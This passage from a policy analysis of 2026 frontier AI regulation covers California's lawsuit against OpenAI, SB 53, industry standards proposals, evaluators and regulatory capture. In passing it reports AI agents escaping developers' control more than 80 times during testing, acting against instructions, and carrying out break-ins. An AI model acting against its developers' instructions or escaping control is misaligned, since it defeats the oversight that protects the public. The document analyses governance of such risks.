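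In the complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but the state complains that OpenAI wouldn't give it the details needed to tell.

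OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri said that since July the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office.

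Pusateri has a point about the other companies, since Anthropic disclosed three break-ins of its own. But that is a weak defence against the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

Under the older laws, the state can seek a court order to change how the company works, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide. Bonta is also asking that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines could be small by comparison. The law allows $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, they would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled.

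If Bonta wins on the deception claim, companies' public promises about safety would become easier to enforce, even those that no AI law requires. But companies could respond by promising less. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it depends on the danger a company creates, not on what it said.

### Who should write the standards?

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has advised the White House, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

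Much of the record supports his view. If California had put Anthropic's old sixfold safety margin into law, every developer would have had to give the state a number that nobody knew how to produce. A law could also have required hacking tests that have since become too easy.

Gallagher agrees that politicians probably shouldn't write the technical standards. But she argues that companies have now shown they write weak standards for themselves, and that auditing won't help if the standards are weak. She says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

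She suggests copying financial accounting. In the United States, the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules for public companies, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees the board. The board has technical expertise that legislators lack, and companies can't choose the definition of profit they are audited against.

The comparison with accounting works better for reporting than for thresholds. A standards board could decide how to state the number of attempts in a hacking test, or what a system card must say about the version tested, and companies could then compare results. Thresholds are harder because nobody can yet measure how much a model adds to the chance of a biological attack, whereas accountants can count money. A board would also have to choose a tolerable level of risk on behalf of the public, and technical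 expertise doesn't give it the authority to do that.

Legislators could do more without writing any tests themselves, by requiring each framework to name the test, the score that triggers a response, the response, and the deadline. Companies would still choose their own methods, as Ball wants, and outsiders could see when a company broke its rule, as they could with xAI's 50% limit. A company could still pick a score that none of its models would reach, so someone else would need to judge whether the score was reasonable.

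### The executives' plans

In the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three want independent testing of models before release. They also want a single body to set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous, but they disagree about who should run that body.

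In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Industry would fund the AI body and the government would oversee it. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point".

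Sam Altman prefers an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members that broke the rules could lose access to AI models and markets. Of the three plans, only this one is built around other countries, and it depends on governments agreeing to punish each other. OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

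Dario Amodei wants to give government the most power. He has compared AI to aviation, cars and medicines, and in June he wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation" than transparency rules (Quartz, 2026). He argued that President Trump's June order should have made testing mandatory for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

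Anthropic's June proposal for legislation gives the detailed version. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but each would have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and would state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

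A federal agency could then fine a company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers legislators several possible limits on this power. One would let the agency act only through a court. Another would let it act only on one of four specific grounds, such as missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the company or its evaluator that the risk was significant. The agency's own view of the risk would not be enough.

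That second limit would protect companies from a president who wanted to punish one of them. It would also make the evaluator's opinion nearly decisive. If a competent evaluator with proper access wrongly cleared a model, an agency that knew about the mistake couldn't block the model.

Another weakness of Anthropic's proposal is that it keeps the requirement in SB 53, California's law, that a loss of control must cause death or injury before a company has to report it. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report its own break-ins in July, a month after the proposal. The proposal is stricter than SB 53 on theft of a model's weights, which companies would have to report even if nobody was hurt.

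In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added a proposal to give government the power to block risky training. This is closer than the June plan to the Seoul commitments, which cover development as well as release. The June plan deals mainly with models that are ready for use, but the July break-in involved models that OpenAI hadn't released.

The table compares these plans with a standards body that three of the companies are preparing, and with a proposal for licensed private regulators. Several entries are inferences, because some of the proposals leave questions open.

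| Plan | Who defines a threshold | Who tests | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under government oversight | Independent testers | The body, once its reviews are compulsory |
| Altman | An international forum | Independent testers | The forum, by withholding models and markets |
| Anthropic and Amodei | Each developer, for four risks named in law | The developer and an independent evaluator | A federal agency, perhaps only through a court |
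| The companies' own standards body | The body, without government oversight | The body | Each company, unless members give the body that power |
| Licensed private regulators | The government sets the goal, and the regulators set the technical rules | The regulators | Presumably the government, or regulators acting under its licence |

Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, should test each other's models (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the skill to find faults and would be keen to find them. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate them, and few companies would willingly show an unreleased model to a competitor.

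### The companies' own standards body

Hassabis's essay led to talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three are now going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The September accord requires auditors, but they have no common standard to use. If the standards body published one soon, auditors at three of the six signatories could check the same things in the same way, and Meta, xAI and Nvidia would face some pressure to adopt it.

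Without government oversight, though, the body would lack FINRA's power over its members. Most American stockbrokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and they lose their business if it expels them. An AI company could leave the new body before a test it expected to fail and still release its model. The members could sign contracts that made leaving expensive, but an agreement among three leading rivals to hold back products might violate antitrust law.

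The body could still be useful if it only wrote standards. Companies could no longer say that nobody knows what a good evaluation looks like, and a legislature or court could later adopt the standards as a legal minimum. SB 53 already requires companies to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", so the attorney general could compare their frameworks with a written consensus.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She told Rubio-Licht that they also need measurement standards, ways to report failed checks outside the company, and a requirement that the company fix what they find. Otherwise evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". The companies' body could supply the measurement standards, but a requirement to fix problems has little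 force unless somebody can punish a company that ignores it.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that the government license and supervise private companies that act as regulators. The government would decide what results it wants, and these regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving them, which could let the rules keep up with the technology. Gallagher recommends the idea but notes that no such institution exists yet.

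Under this system the government would decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, and leave the technical questions to specialists. This deals with the main weakness of the accounting comparison. The difficulty is supervising the regulators. If developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient, and the government has to notice. That would be easy for something like minor car accidents, because cars under a lax regulator would soon have more of them. But a regulator that did a bad job of preventing AI catastrophes might have a perfect record for years before the first one happened.

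The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by how they work, for example by giving them models with known dangerous abilities and seeing which regulators find those abilities. This would take considerable expertise, and private regulators were appealing partly because the government would need less of it.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of all these plans warn of regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Next Web makes the usual argument, that certification would require lawyers and security teams that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford but start-ups and developers of open models can't. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the same term about Amodei's November plan.

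The existing laws and Anthropic's June proposal largely avoid this by exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's proposal would still cover a start-up with little revenue if it spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, but it could probably afford legal help. Open models are a harder case because if a standard required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, nobody could certify a model whose weights people had already downloaded, even if the risk was small.

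Capture could also make the rules too weak, and this seems the more likely danger for a body set up by three of the companies it tests. It could happen without bad faith, because each company would naturally prefer standards close to what it already does, and the easiest standards to agree on would be ones all three can already meet. A good early sign would be a published standard that at least one of the three fails.
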